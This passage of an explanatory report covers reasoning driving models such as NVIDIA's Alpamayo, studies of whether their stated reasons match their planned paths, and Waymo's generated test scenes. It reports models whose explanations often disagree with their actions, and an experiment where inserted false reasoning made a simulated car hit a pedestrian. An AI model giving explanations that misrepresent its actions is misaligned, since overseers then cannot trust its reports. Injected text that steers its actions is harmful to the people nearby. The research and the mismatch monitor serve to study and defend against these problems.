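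A smaller network, the action expert, then produces the path. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), each layer of the action expert uses the backbone's stored internal values for the entire sequence, including the images and the reasoning trace. The reasoning trace can therefore influence the path, but the action expert can also produce the path from the images without using the trace.

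The action expert uses a method called flow matching. During training, engineers mix a human driver's recorded controls with random noise:

mixture = t × driver's controls + (1 − t) × noise

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the driver's actual controls). The network learns to predict the difference between the controls and the noise, which gives the direction in which to change the mixture. When driving, it turns pure noise into a usable set of controls in five or ten steps. Different starting noise can lead to different paths. This helps at a fork, where a network that averaged the left and right turns would steer between them.

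The finished controls consist of 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second. Each pair gives an acceleration and a curvature, which measures how sharply the car turns. The software converts them into a path step by step:

new speed = speed + 0.1 × acceleration

new heading = heading + curvature × distance covered in that step

This prevents the model from producing a path in which the car jumps sideways. In NVIDIA's comparison, 97% of paths generated with flow matching kept acceleration within a comfortable range, versus 44% for a model that generates its path as a series of tokens.

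### How NVIDIA produced the reasons

The model needed examples of reasons to learn how to write them. NVIDIA found that explanations in existing driving datasets often gave vague advice such as "be cautious", or mentioned sunny weather that was irrelevant to the driver's decision. Some referred to events that happened later in the video, so a model trained on them could learn to cite causes it could not yet observe.

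NVIDIA's alternative, the Chain of Causation dataset, links each explanation to a decision and to the evidence available at the time. NVIDIA uses rules to select 20-second clips in which the driver had a clear decision to make, such as slowing for a pedestrian or going round roadworks. When the driver is reacting to an event, the key moment is usually half a second before they change speed or direction.

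Human labellers first watch only the two seconds before that moment and mark what could affect the decision. They then watch the next six seconds and discard the clip if the driving was illegal or unsafe. Otherwise, they choose the driver's decision from a fixed list of 15, seven about speed and eight about steering, and write a sentence or two linking it to the causes they marked. A second person checks each label, and experienced auditors review 10% to 20% of them.

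People labelled only about a tenth of the dataset's 700,000 video segments. For the rest, software detected changes in the car's motion, and models such as GPT-5 wrote the explanations. GPT-5 also judged label quality and agreed with human judges 92% of the time. It scored the structured explanations 133% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones.

All these explanations are reconstructions, because nobody asked the drivers why they slowed down or moved over. A labeller who knows what a driver did can usually find a plausible cause in the preceding two seconds. The labels are still useful for training, but the model learns what an observer would consider a good reason, which may differ from the driver's actual reason.

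### Rewarding sound reasons and matching actions

After training on these examples, the model could still write reasons that did not fit the scene or the path it planned. NVIDIA corrected this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to the same problem and training makes the better ones more likely. Each answer is scored by its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward.

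The reward has three components. Another AI model compares the reasoning trace with the labelled one and grades it from 0 to 5. A set of rules compares the path with the behaviour described in the trace and gives 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 otherwise. The last component favours smooth paths that stay close to the human driver's and avoid collisions.

| Training | Reasoning grade, 0–5 | Agreement of reasons and path | Average path error | Close encounters |
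|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus reward for agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded the model only for its reasons, the explanations improved but the paths matched them less often. Good explanations are therefore weak evidence of good driving. Even the fully trained model's path did not match its explanation in about one case in six, though in some of these cases the rules used to compare them may have failed to interpret the explanation.

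The agreement score also cannot show that the stated reasons caused the action. The same internal signals could produce both a sentence about slowing down and a path that slows down, without either affecting the other. Researchers would have to change the reasons and see whether the path changed too.

### A construction site, before and after

One of the paper's examples shows a wet road with a red car ahead and construction barriers beside the path of the car the model is driving. Before reinforcement learning, the model's trace described its car following the red one at a steady speed with nothing to react to. Afterwards, the trace mentioned the traffic cones and described the car moving slightly to the right to avoid the barriers.

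The grader would have marked the first trace down for describing the wrong behaviour and missing the cause. Under the agreement check, a trace about moving right earns that part of the reward only if the path also goes right. On the road, the backbone would write the sentence from the camera images, and the action expert would then generate controls for a slight curve to the right.

The improvement matters for safety, but the hazard was of a known kind, since going round construction objects is one of the 16 types of situation that NVIDIA selected for labelling. The model applied what it had learned about roadworks to a new arrangement of barriers, which is at most a modest form of abstraction.

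### What NVIDIA's tests found

NVIDIA compared Alpamayo-R1 with a version trained on the same clips that produced only a path. In tests on recorded drives, each model generated six paths per scene, and the score was the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of the six. This measure is generous because a real car has to choose one path without a human driver's path to compare it with.

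| | Path only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Path error, ordinary scenes | 0.834 m | 0.794 m |
| Path error, hard scenes | 0.994 m | 0.868 m |
| Left the road in simulation | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Close encounter in simulation | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Distance between such events | 0.38 km ± 0.04 | 0.50 km ± 0.08 |
| Same, leaving out rear-end encounters | 0.86 km ± 0.11 | 0.87 km ± 0.18 |
| Time per decision | 29 ms | 99 ms |

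The error fell by about 12% in hard scenes and 5% in ordinary ones, so reasons helped most where NVIDIA expected them to. However, a third version, which named the car's basic movements without explaining them, had an error of 0.928 metres in the hard scenes. About half of the improvement in those scenes therefore came from stating what the car would do, and the rest from stating why.

The simulation results are less certain. NVIDIA used AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives and lets the model control the car, so that a mistake affects what happens next. The test covered 75 difficult scenes lasting 20 seconds each. The paper reports a 25% reduction in close encounters, but that is a fall from 4% to 3% of the 75 scenes, a difference of less than one scene, and the margins of error overlap. The reduction in cars leaving the road, from about 13 scenes to eight, is more convincing.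 Other vehicles and pedestrians followed their recorded movements whatever the simulated car did, so the test could not show how they would have responded.

The reasoning took 70 of the 99 milliseconds, and a car at 70 mph travels about 2.2 metres in those 70 milliseconds. That is a small delay to accept if the reasons improve the driving. NVIDIA kept it short by limiting the reasoning trace to about 40 tokens, roughly two short sentences, and measured the time on a powerful workstation processor.

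NVIDIA also had the model drive a test vehicle through city traffic without human intervention. In the paper's example, the car stops at a red light and then turns. The test shows that the model can control a real car, but a red light is not a rare event. The paper gives no mileage for the test and no comparison with the path-only version.

### Versions 1.5 and 2

The first public release had about 10 billion adjustable values. In March 2026 NVIDIA released Alpamayo 1.5, which is similar in size but has a newer backbone. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) describes a model that can work with different numbers of cameras, follow written directions such as "turn left in 200m" and answer questions about a scene.

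Alpamayo 2 Super followed in August. It has 34 billion adjustable values and can use seven cameras to cover all sides of the car. Its training data, described in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), include about 115,000 hours of video and 3.7 million reasoning traces, more than five times as many traces as in the original dataset.

The gains in driving were small for such a large increase. On 1,434 difficult recorded scenes, the error of the best of six paths fell from 0.916 metres with version 1.5 to 0.911 metres. In AlpaSim, now with 913 scenes, the score rose from 1.37 ± 0.10 to 1.50 ± 0.13. These are NVIDIA's own comparisons, but KITScenes LongTail provides independent scores for both versions.

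Alpamayo 2 Super is too large to run in a car. NVIDIA intends developers to use its outputs mainly to train smaller models or label new recordings. In November, NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Edge, which has a backbone of 2 billion adjustable values and writes reasons only when they are needed. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports a time of 160 to 190 milliseconds from camera image to path on the company's in-car computer. A car at 70 mph travels 5 to 6 metres in that time.

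Reasoning only when necessary saves time in routine driving, but it brings back a weakness of the 2024 proposal. The model has to detect that a scene is unusual before it starts to reason about it, and it may fail to do so when the hazard is unfamiliar.

### Other ways to design a driving model

Other models connect language to driving differently. In SteerVLA (2026), a vision-language model writes detailed instructions, which a separate driving model carries out. Alpamayo writes its reasons in full before it produces a path, whereas dVLM-AD (2025) fills in both over repeated passes, so each can influence the other. The dVLM-AD paper reports closer agreement between the reasons and the path than in models that write one token at a time.

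In November 2026 KE:SAI released a model that raises the question of whether a driving model needs words. It has 68 million adjustable values, less than a hundredth as many as Alpamayo 1.5. It learned only by imitation, from about 1,800 hours of public recordings, and training took less than a day. Yet it scored higher in AlpaSim than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5.

KE:SAI's method is designed to prevent these shortcuts. The network first learns to interpret camera images without the car's speed as an input, so it cannot simply maintain that speed. It receives the speed later, and hints about the route only in the final stage, when training withholds each hint 91% of the time to stop the network from depending on them.

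The result is limited evidence against reasoning, because KE:SAI's training data included about seven hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes, which may have helped it in that simulator. But it does show that a higher AlpaSim score does not reliably indicate better reasoning. Some failures that builders blame on a lack of reasoning may come from how they trained their imitation models.

### Whether general training answers the critics

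The critics' third premise is that learning systems only match new scenes to old examples. If this means old driving examples, it does not describe Alpamayo, because the model's backbone also learned from images and text about homes, warehouses, hospitals and factories. Its training data may not include a wardrobe on a motorway, but it could have learned from this other material that wardrobes are heavy and do not move out of the way.

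Some evidence suggests that general knowledge of this kind carries over to driving. On NVIDIA's own test of reasoning about driving scenes, the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 scored 0.502, while Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433 despite being trained on millions of driving explanations. GPT-5.5 did not have to drive the car or answer within a fraction of a second, so the scores compare how well the models understand a scene, not how well they control a car. Still, a machine evidently does not need specialist driving training to explain an unusual traffic scene.

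Critics can reply that Alpamayo's reasons are themselves copies. The model learned to write them from labelled examples, and the AI grader rewarded it when its reasons resembled further labelled examples. *Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that training on labels alone may lead a model to memorise common patterns of reasoning without a deeper understanding of causes. Reinforcement learning was meant to correct this, but its reward for reasons still depends on the labels.

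The fixed list of 15 decisions adds to the problem because it includes neither sounding the horn nor backing away, the two actions McCallion suggested for the Las Vegas shuttle. A trace with a decision outside the list scores zero on the agreement check, even if the decision is sensible. Labellers also discard illegal driving, so the human-labelled data should contain no example of a driver carefully breaking a rule to leave a blocked one-way street like Brooks's.

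The model may still be able to reason abstractly despite these objections. People also learn from other people's explanations, and a short list of responses is enough for most hazards. A driver who finds a wardrobe, a cow or a fallen tree in the road will usually slow down, stop or go round it. The abstract step is connecting the new object with one of those responses, and NVIDIA left the list of possible causes open.

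NVIDIA separated its training and test scenes by location, so the model was tested in unfamiliar places but could have trained on other examples of the same hazards. A stronger test would remove one kind of hazard, such as fallen cargo, from all the driving recordings and labels used in training, and then check whether the model could handle it. NVIDIA's *Physical AI AV Reasoning Challenge* (2026) uses a test set that the company calls out-of-distribution, but the situations it lists include roadworks and complex intersections, which are familiar kinds of situation even when a particular scene is unusual.

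The training method is also poorly suited to teaching the model to anticipate hazards that develop slowly, such as a badly tied load. NVIDIA includes some clips in which a driver prepares for a manoeuvre, such as waiting for a gap before changing lanes. But its labelling rules give priority to the immediate cause of a decision over background conditions, and the model receives only two seconds of video. A stack of boards that leans a little further at every bend would look almost still in that time.

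## KITScenes LongTail: whether driving models act on their stated reasons

NVIDIA's own tests showed that Alpamayo's path usually matched its explanation, but they did not show whether the explanation affected the path. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) studied this question in ten models from several developers in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. The researchers, most of them at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, compared the actions each model stated with the path it then planned. For some models, they also removed the written reasons to see whether the planning got worse.

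In one example from KITScenes LongTail, part of the lane ahead is closed. The closure appears in the model's reasoning trace, which ends with the conclusion that the car should slow down and steer slightly left, but the planned path goes straight on at the same speed.

### How the researchers chose the scenes

The KITScenes LongTail dataset contains 1,000 nine-second recordings collected over two years in Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. Each scene comes with an instruction, such as "overtake truck driving on the right", and the path an expert driver took. A model has to plan the last five seconds. The main results come from 400 scenes set aside for testing.

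The researchers picked some scenes by hand, including road closures, accidents, a climate protest and roadworks at night. They also looked for bad weather and construction zones. They judged what else was rare by comparison with nuScenes, an older driving dataset from Boston and Singapore. About 88% of its scenes take place in daylight, so they treated night driving as rare. Its top speed is about 60 km/h, so they added overtaking and lane changes at more than 100 km/h. They also included some ordinary intersections, where there are several possible paths, to test whether a model follows its instruction.

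These scenes are rarer than those in nuScenes, but many are familiar to drivers. Alpamayo 2's training video probably includes plenty of snowy roads and fast overtaking, so the dataset tests demanding driving more than hazards absent from training.

### Scoring the planned path

NVIDIA's tests measure how far a model's planned path is from a human driver's. *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2026) points out in a case study of KITScenes that this measure ignores other valid manoeuvres. Wagner and colleagues instead use a multi-maneuver score, which compares the plan with several reference paths and takes its value from the most similar one.

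| Most similar reference path | Score |
|---|---|
| The expert's path | 10 |
| The same manoeuvre, 20% too fast or too slow | 7 |
| A reasonable manoeuvre that ignores the instruction | 4 |
| None of them | 3.5 |
| Leaving the road without crashing | 1 |
| Crashing | 0 |

A jerky or winding plan loses up to two points. A plan matches a reference path fully if it stays within a permitted distance of it, which depends on speed. Beyond that distance, the similarity falls steadily:

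similarity = 1 − (distance − permitted distance) / permitted distance

In one example, a planned left turn most closely matched the reference path that turned too slowly, with a similarity of 0.75, so it scored 0.75 × 7 = 5.25.

The scenes are recordings, so other road users do not react to the model's plan. To check whether the score is still useful, the researchers compared it with results from a live driving simulation. The correlation was 0.59, which is stronger than for plain distance from the expert's path (−0.45) but far from perfect.

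### Comparing the words with the path

The coherence score covers a speed action and a steering action for the first three seconds, and another pair for the last two. Each action has five possible labels, such as "decelerate slightly" or "steer to the left". Fixed rules label the path by its changes in speed and direction. To label the reasoning trace, a small language model turns each relevant passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software chooses the label with the most similar list. This method was right about 95% of the time in a check with reworded actions in English, Spanish and Chinese.

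The coherence score is the share of the four actions that match. A scene is fully coherent if they all do.

One scene from the dataset shows how the two scores work together. A car is in the middle lane of a motorway at about 110 km/h and has just passed a truck. Its instruction is to use the right lane. The expert holds the same speed, steers slightly right to change lanes, then slightly left to straighten up.

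Suppose a model writes down these actions but plans a path straight along the middle lane at constant speed. The path matches both speed actions but neither steering action, so the coherence score is 0.5. The path is safe but ignores the instruction, so it would receive a planning score of 4 if it closely matched a reference path of that kind. If the model had followed its stated actions as the expert did, it would have scored 1.0 for coherence and 10 for planning.

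### How well the models planned

Most of the driving models that reason did better than the older end-to-end models. Alpamayo 2 averaged 5.06, Alpamayo 1.5 averaged 4.69 and Xiaomi's OneVL averaged 3.91. Two end-to-end models without reasoning, UniAD and DMAD, averaged 3.29 and 3.52. AutoVLA also writes out its reasoning but averaged only 3.13, below both.

These scores are still modest. Even Alpamayo 2 had a median of 3.5, the score for a smooth plan that resembles none of the reference paths. Its average distance from the expert's path was 2.51 metres, down from 3.30 for its predecessor, which is a clearer improvement than in NVIDIA's own tests.

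The comparison does not show that reasoning caused the better results. UniAD dates from 2023, and the models also differ in size and training data.

### How often the words and the path disagreed

The table includes three general-purpose models and three "embodied" models built for robots and other physical tasks. The win rate is the share of disagreements, excluding ties, in which the stated actions scored better than the planned path.

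| Model | Planning score | Fully coherent scenes | Win rate of stated actions | Planning score if the car follows them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 14% | 38% | 4.69 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 16% | 46% | 4.30 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 39% | 80% | 4.42 |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 29% | 86% | 3.90 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (embodied) | 4.40 | 44% | 68% | 4.55 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 (embodied) | 3.65 | 50% | 76% | 4.01 |
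| Molmo2-ER (embodied) | 2.15 | 3% | 80% | 3.49 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (general) | 4.18 | 33% | 68% | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (general) | 4.05 | 39% | 61% | 4.10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (general) | 3.57 | 30% | 85% | 3.89 |

The path departed from at least one stated action in 50% to 97% of scenes, depending on the model. A single mismatch is enough to count a scene, so these figures make the models look less consistent than they are. On average, between half and about three-quarters of the individual actions matched. For Alpamayo 1.5, 61% matched. If each of four actions had an independent 61% chance of matching, all four would match 14% of the time, close to the 16% the researchers measured.

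Alpamayo 2 planned best but was fully coherent in only 14% of scenes, while the general-purpose models reached 30% to 39% without special training in driving. The general-purpose models were small versions, so the results may not hold for their developers' strongest models. They also had an advantage, because their instructions listed the permitted actions and asked for all four, whereas Alpamayo wrote its usual short trace. When asked to reason in Spanish or Chinese, the general-purpose models were fully coherent in 21% to 42% of scenes.

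OneVL was the most coherent of the four driving models, but its text cannot influence its path, because it computes the path from internal values and produces the text in a separate part of the network. Cosmos-Reason2's 50% may also be misleading. The model often copied the car's past path into its answer, and the researchers replaced such answers with a straight path at constant speed. Any trace that recommended holding speed and going straight would agree with that replacement.

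The steering rule may also exaggerate disagreement, because it measures the path against a straight line along the car's initial heading and ignores bends in the road. At 110 km/h a car covers about 92 metres in three seconds. If it follows a bend with a radius of 2 km, it ends up about 2.1 metres to one side of that line (92² / (2 × 2,000)). At this speed the rule counts an offset of 0.6 metres or more as steering left or right, so a trace about keeping to the lane could be scored as a mismatch.

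Human judges found much more agreement. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 traces and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated scenes. They excluded a third of the traces as unreliable, mostly because the camera images did not support what the traces described. Of the remaining 100, 74% matched the path. In one case, the trace called for a nudge to the left, but the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. The judges counted this as a match because the lane bent right and the car had moved left within it.

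The 74% and 16% figures differ partly because the scenes differ and partly because the definitions of a match differ, so there is no single figure for how often Alpamayo departs from its stated reasons. But even by the more generous measure, about a quarter of its sound explanations came with a path that didn't match them.

### Whether the words or the path were better

To score the stated actions, Wagner and colleagues turned them into paths with a simple mathematical model of a car. Above 60 km/h, for example, "decelerate slightly" becomes braking at 1.7 m/s². For eight of the ten models, when the stated action disagreed with the model's own path, the path built from the stated action scored better in 61% to 86% of cases. They conclude that most of these models reason adequately about what to do but fail to turn that into a path.

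The conversion may explain some of these wins. The researchers tuned it to expert driving in the 500 KITScenes training scenes, while none of the ten models had been trained on the dataset. The general-purpose models also had to write their paths as 25 pairs of coordinates, which is awkward for a language model. A win may therefore reflect the car model's better paths, even when the stated reasons are unremarkable. This could be tested by giving the car model the same simple instruction in every scene, such as holding speed and going straight, and measuring how much the scores still improve.

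For both Alpamayo models, the planned path won more often, and following the stated actions lowered their scores. The conversion from actions to a path may partly explain this too. When the researchers used the car model to convert the expert's own actions into a path, it scored only 5.93 out of 10, because a few broad labels cannot describe a precise path. This loss of detail can lower a strong planner's score more than a weak one's.

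### Removing and corrupting the reasons

Wagner and colleagues then tested whether the models' paths depended on their reasoning. They kept Alpamayo's reasoning trace from reaching the part of the network that produces the path, stopped AutoVLA from writing a trace, and removed the internal values that OneVL uses for reasoning.

| Planning score | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
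| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 |

Removing the reasoning made little difference, and three of the four models did slightly better without it. An earlier study, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), had a similar result with models trained for the purpose. Their plans barely changed without the reasoning but got much worse without information about the car's motion and route.

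In the second experiment, the researchers corrupted Alpamayo's traces by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a high temperature, one trace began with an instruction to slow down and then turned into fragments of code and text in several languages. The coherence score fell sharply, but the planning score fell much less.

These experiments suggest that Alpamayo can plan about as well from the camera images alone. They also make it unlikely that its lead over the older models comes from the reasons it writes while driving. NVIDIA's finding that a version with reasons beat a path-only version could still be correct, because learning to explain decisions may improve a network even if the explanations don't affect how it later drives.

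However, neither experiment shows whether the stated reasons can change the path. If a reasoning trace repeats what the images already show, removing it won't lower the score, even if a different trace would have sent the car elsewhere. Replacing the trace with nonsense doesn't give the model another action to follow. The average score could also stay the same while many paths change, some for the better and some for the worse. A more direct test is to replace the reasons with different ones that still make sense.

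### Giving a model different reasons

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, ran this test in a live simulation at Uber AV Labs. On an empty road, they replaced Alpamayo 1.5's own reasons with text about a car ahead. After 5.9 seconds, the simulated car had travelled 20.1 metres less than it did with the model's own reasons. Text about a pedestrian shortened the distance by 14.9 metres. Reinserting the model's own reasons by the same method made no clear difference, so the replacement procedure did not cause the shorter distances.

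Inserted text could also make a model drive into a real hazard. Alpamayo 1.5 normally stopped for a pedestrian near the kerb, but when the researchers repeatedly inserted text describing a clear road, it hit the pedestrian in all four trials. With the pedestrian in the middle of the lane, the same text led to a collision in three of four trials. The text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. The stated reasons seem to affect driving most when the visual evidence is weak.

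Nguyen and colleagues warn that their figures are probably upper bounds. Alpamayo learned from real video, and the simulator's artificial images may have weakened its vision and made it rely more on text.

The same study shows that a model's actions can match its stated reasons even when the meaning of those reasons doesn't affect what it does. The actions of a model called ORION often matched its words, but shuffling the words of one reasoning trace did not change its effect on the planned path. A string that repeated the word "depicts" slowed the path even more than a coherent explanation did.

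*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, October 2026) reported a similar test with real recordings. The researchers changed the meaning of each model's stated decision, for example from nudging right to nudging left, and subtracted the effect of a rewording that kept the meaning. For Alpamayo 1.5, the most effective edits moved the path an average of 0.64 metres more than the rewording did, and 2.1 metres more by its end. The average shift was 19% of the shift caused by blanking the cameras.

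Manalu and colleagues call this weak coupling. It is weak compared with the effect of vision, but 2 metres can decide whether a car clears an obstacle. Like Nguyen and colleagues, they found that the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's words affects its driving, though the effect appears to be limited on real images. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found no effect when they gave the model contradictory reasons, but they tried this on only one scene.

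Manalu and colleagues also compared the direction each model stated with the path it planned. Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance, although bends in the road may account for some mismatches. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes from another dataset. But deleting AutoVLA's reasons altered its path more than changing their meaning did, so this high agreement is not good evidence that the model follows its reasons.

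The researchers then edited objects out of the video. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. After they removed an object, its trace changed to a nudge left for a different reason, but its path stayed almost the same. Across the scenes they tested, the removed objects no longer appeared in the models' traces, but the paths did not always match the new explanations.

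### Abstraction in the words but not in the steering

In the closed-lane example, the trace connects the closure with a suitable response, but the path does not follow that response. This suggests a different failure from the one critics describe, which is that a computer cannot reason about an unfamiliar scene. The eight models whose stated actions usually won may do some of the abstraction critics ask for in their written reasoning without using it to steer. Such a model would still be unsafe, but engineers would need to improve the link between its reasoning and its path rather than invent a new kind of reasoning.

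This explanation is weakest for the best planners. Alpamayo's paths are usually better than the actions it states, and its reasoning traces are least reliable where reasoning should help most. Yu and colleagues judged 40 of its 52 traces about following another vehicle to be reliable, but only 16 of 42 about changing lanes and three of eight about giving way.

Training a model to drive may even weaken its reasoning. Chembu and colleagues asked models what caused a car's behaviour and what would have changed it. Cosmos-Reason2, from the model family that Alpamayo is built on, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 36.9% for Alpamayo 1.5. Alpamayo scored below the 46% or so expected from random guessing, and the test counted unreadable answers as wrong, so part of the gap may come from how Alpamayo answers questions. Across 13 models, the share of correct answers was almost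 unrelated to the accuracy of the models' paths.

Wagner and colleagues note that a model may reason in internal values that it never puts into words, so a path that does not follow the written reasons could still come from more than pattern matching. Experienced drivers seem to do something similar when they recognise a hazard from practice and slow down. But hidden reasoning is hard to verify, so developers cannot use a good path as proof of it.

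The study is also a limited test of the claim about unforeseen hazards. It did not exclude any kind of hazard from the models' training or score how early they responded to warning signs. None of the ten models was software used by an operating robotaxi service, so the results may not apply to the driverless cars already on public roads.

### Making a car follow its reasons

Developers are trying several ways to tie a model's actions more closely to its stated reasons. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) describes a model that replaces free text with two to six short codes for driving decisions, which directly guide the path. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) adds a training reward for reasons that a separate network judges faithful to the model's actions. NVIDIA's training appears to have had some effect, since Nguyen and colleagues found that replacement reasons influenced Alpamayo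 1.5 three to five times as much as they influenced an earlier version released without reinforcement learning.

A car that follows its stated reasons more closely will also follow them when they are wrong, as the trials with the pedestrian near the kerb showed. Yu and colleagues propose instead treating a mismatch between the path and the stated reasons as a warning. In their sample, 7 of the 26 paths that contradicted a reliable trace were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. Their best automatic monitor, which also received a map of the lanes, caught 21 of the 26 contradictions and raised four false alarms. A car could use such a warning to switch to its fallback if the check finishes in time. The monitor would still miss a dangerous path that matches the stated reasons.

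## The Waymo World Model: rehearsing events no car has met

Developers can also prepare a car for rare hazards by finding or making more examples of them, whether or not its reasoning improves. For years they have searched fleet recordings for rare events, staged others on closed tracks and asked the public for stories. In February 2026 Waymo announced a model that generates scenes on request, including some that its cars have never encountered.

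### Searching the logs

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of rare events that Waymo built for end-to-end driving models. The dataset contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each. Software searched Waymo's driving logs using rules for particular kinds of event, such as a cyclist losing control nearby or a vehicle cutting aggressively across the lane. The foreign-object category covers animals, large boxes, glass, metal, flooded roads and roadside fires. Engineers also used Google's Gemini model to search for particular unusual objects.

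In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the automated search selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of those, which left 0.03% of the total, or about one mile in every 3,100. At that rate the average American would drive about three such miles a year, so many of these events are familiar to experienced drivers even though they are rare in a training set. Others are stranger, such as a falling scooter that the car had to avoid.

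Training on these scenes seems to help a little. Xu and colleagues scored models by how closely their planned paths matched paths that human raters preferred. A simple driving model's score on other rare scenes rose from 7.14 to 7.22 out of 10 after it was trained on the dataset. Giving the model more cameras raised the score by another 0.08.

A search of this kind finds only events that fit someone's description, and only if a car in the fleet has recorded them.

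### Staging scenes and asking the public

Waymo stages scenes at Castle, a former air force base in California, so that it doesn't have to wait for them to happen. On an early press visit, Consumer Reports watched four employees play a careless moving crew and spill boxes from a truck in front of a test car. The car stopped short of the boxes, let an oncoming car pass and then drove round the boxes. The crew repeated the test twice with slightly different timing.

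By 2020 the company had more than 40,000 staged scenarios, including garbage falling from the truck ahead and a person walking out of a portable toilet into the street, according to Waymo (2020). Some ideas came from crash databases and test drivers. Staff imagined others that Waymo had never seen on a public road. Engineers could then simulate hundreds of variations of a staged scene, for example by changing another road user's speed or position to make a collision harder to avoid (Waymo, 2022). They built scenes entirely in software when staging them would be too dangerous.

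D-RISK, a £3 million British project, asked the public for edge cases. Its survey ran from December 2020 to February 2021 and drew 1,034 usable responses, which supplied 411 cases. According to the project's report, 30% of them were near misses, which accident reports leave out. In DG Cities' *D-RISK*, one driver describes a wheel that came off an oncoming car and rolled downhill towards them. Autocar's *Under the skin* reports that another driver swerved to avoid a cow and nearly hit a table in the fast lane. Cows and fallen furniture are both known hazards, but few training sets would contain one straight after the other. Autocar adds that even invented stories could be useful if they were plausible.

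The project's evidence that its library improved driving is weak. Traffic Technology Today reported a six-fold improvement in detecting collision risks, but D-RISK's report describes cars that reacted six times faster. These are different measurements, and neither account gives the figures behind them. A £2 million successor, DeepSafe, aimed to turn edge cases into simulated sensor data for training, according to DG Cities' *DeepSafe awarded £2m to unlock next phase*.

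### How the Waymo World Model generates a scene

A world model is a network that simulates how a scene would look and unfold. Waymo says that most such models in the industry learn only from a company's own driving recordings, which limits them to what its cars have met. Waymo started with Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind had trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. A network can learn from such videos how an elephant walks or how water spreads, even if no car has recorded it.

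Waymo then trained the model further on driving so that it produces lidar data as well as camera images. The two must match, or the driving software will receive contradictory evidence. If the images show an elephant 20 metres ahead, for example, the lidar points must trace a surface of the same shape at the same distance.

Engineers can control the result in three ways:

- **Text.** A written instruction can change the weather or time of day, or call up an entire scene.
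- **Scene layout.** Engineers can place other road users, direct their behaviour, and alter the road or its traffic signals.
- **Driving action.** The scene responds to how the simulated car moves. The driving software receives generated sensor data and chooses an action, and the world model generates what the sensors would record next.

Engineers can use the world model to replay a real encounter with different driving actions, for example to check whether a car that gave way could safely have gone ahead. Simulators that reconstruct a recorded drive have trouble with this, because the recording may not show what the car would see from another route. The world model fills in the missing views with plausible images, though these may differ from what was there.

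The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into matching camera and lidar data. Waymo demonstrates this with scenic drives in Norway, Utah and California. The same method could turn another driver's video of a rare accident into a test for Waymo's software, based largely on a real event.

### The tornado, the elephant and the furniture

Waymo's examples include a tornado, a drive out of a raging fire, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and on a street lined with palm trees. The cars also meet an elephant, a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex and a tumbleweed the size of a car.

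Many of these are new examples of known kinds of hazard. A car that treats the elephant as a large animal, or simply as a solid object that moves, can stop and wait. The tornado is harder, because stopping in its path could be the wrong response. The flooded street is less unusual than it seems, since Waymo's cars have encountered real floods.

In one example, the simulated car follows a vehicle with furniture balanced precariously on top, much like the lorry with the loose strap. This would be a good test of anticipation, but Waymo does not say whether its car dropped back, and none of its captions describes an object falling.

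The clips show what the simulator can generate, but they are not evidence that Waymo's cars have become safer. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out that the company published no benchmark results or independent evaluations with the clips.

### What generated scenes can miss or get wrong

Engineers can now simulate an event without a recording of it, but someone or something still has to propose the event. Czarnecki found more than two thirds of the hazards in his catalogue only by searching real recordings, so a company that relied on prompts alone could miss many of them.

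The generated sensor data may also be wrong. If no Waymo car has met a tornado, the fleet has no lidar recording of one. The model then has to extrapolate from general video and from lidar recordings of other scenes, and engineers have little to check the result against. A car could handle the generated tornado well and still misinterpret real lidar readings from dust and flying debris.

Errors in motion can be hard to see. At 50 km/h, a braking car needs about 12 metres to stop on a dry road and about 49 metres on snow with a quarter of the grip. A video could show convincing snow and a car that still stops in 12 metres. Software trained on that video would learn to brake far too late.

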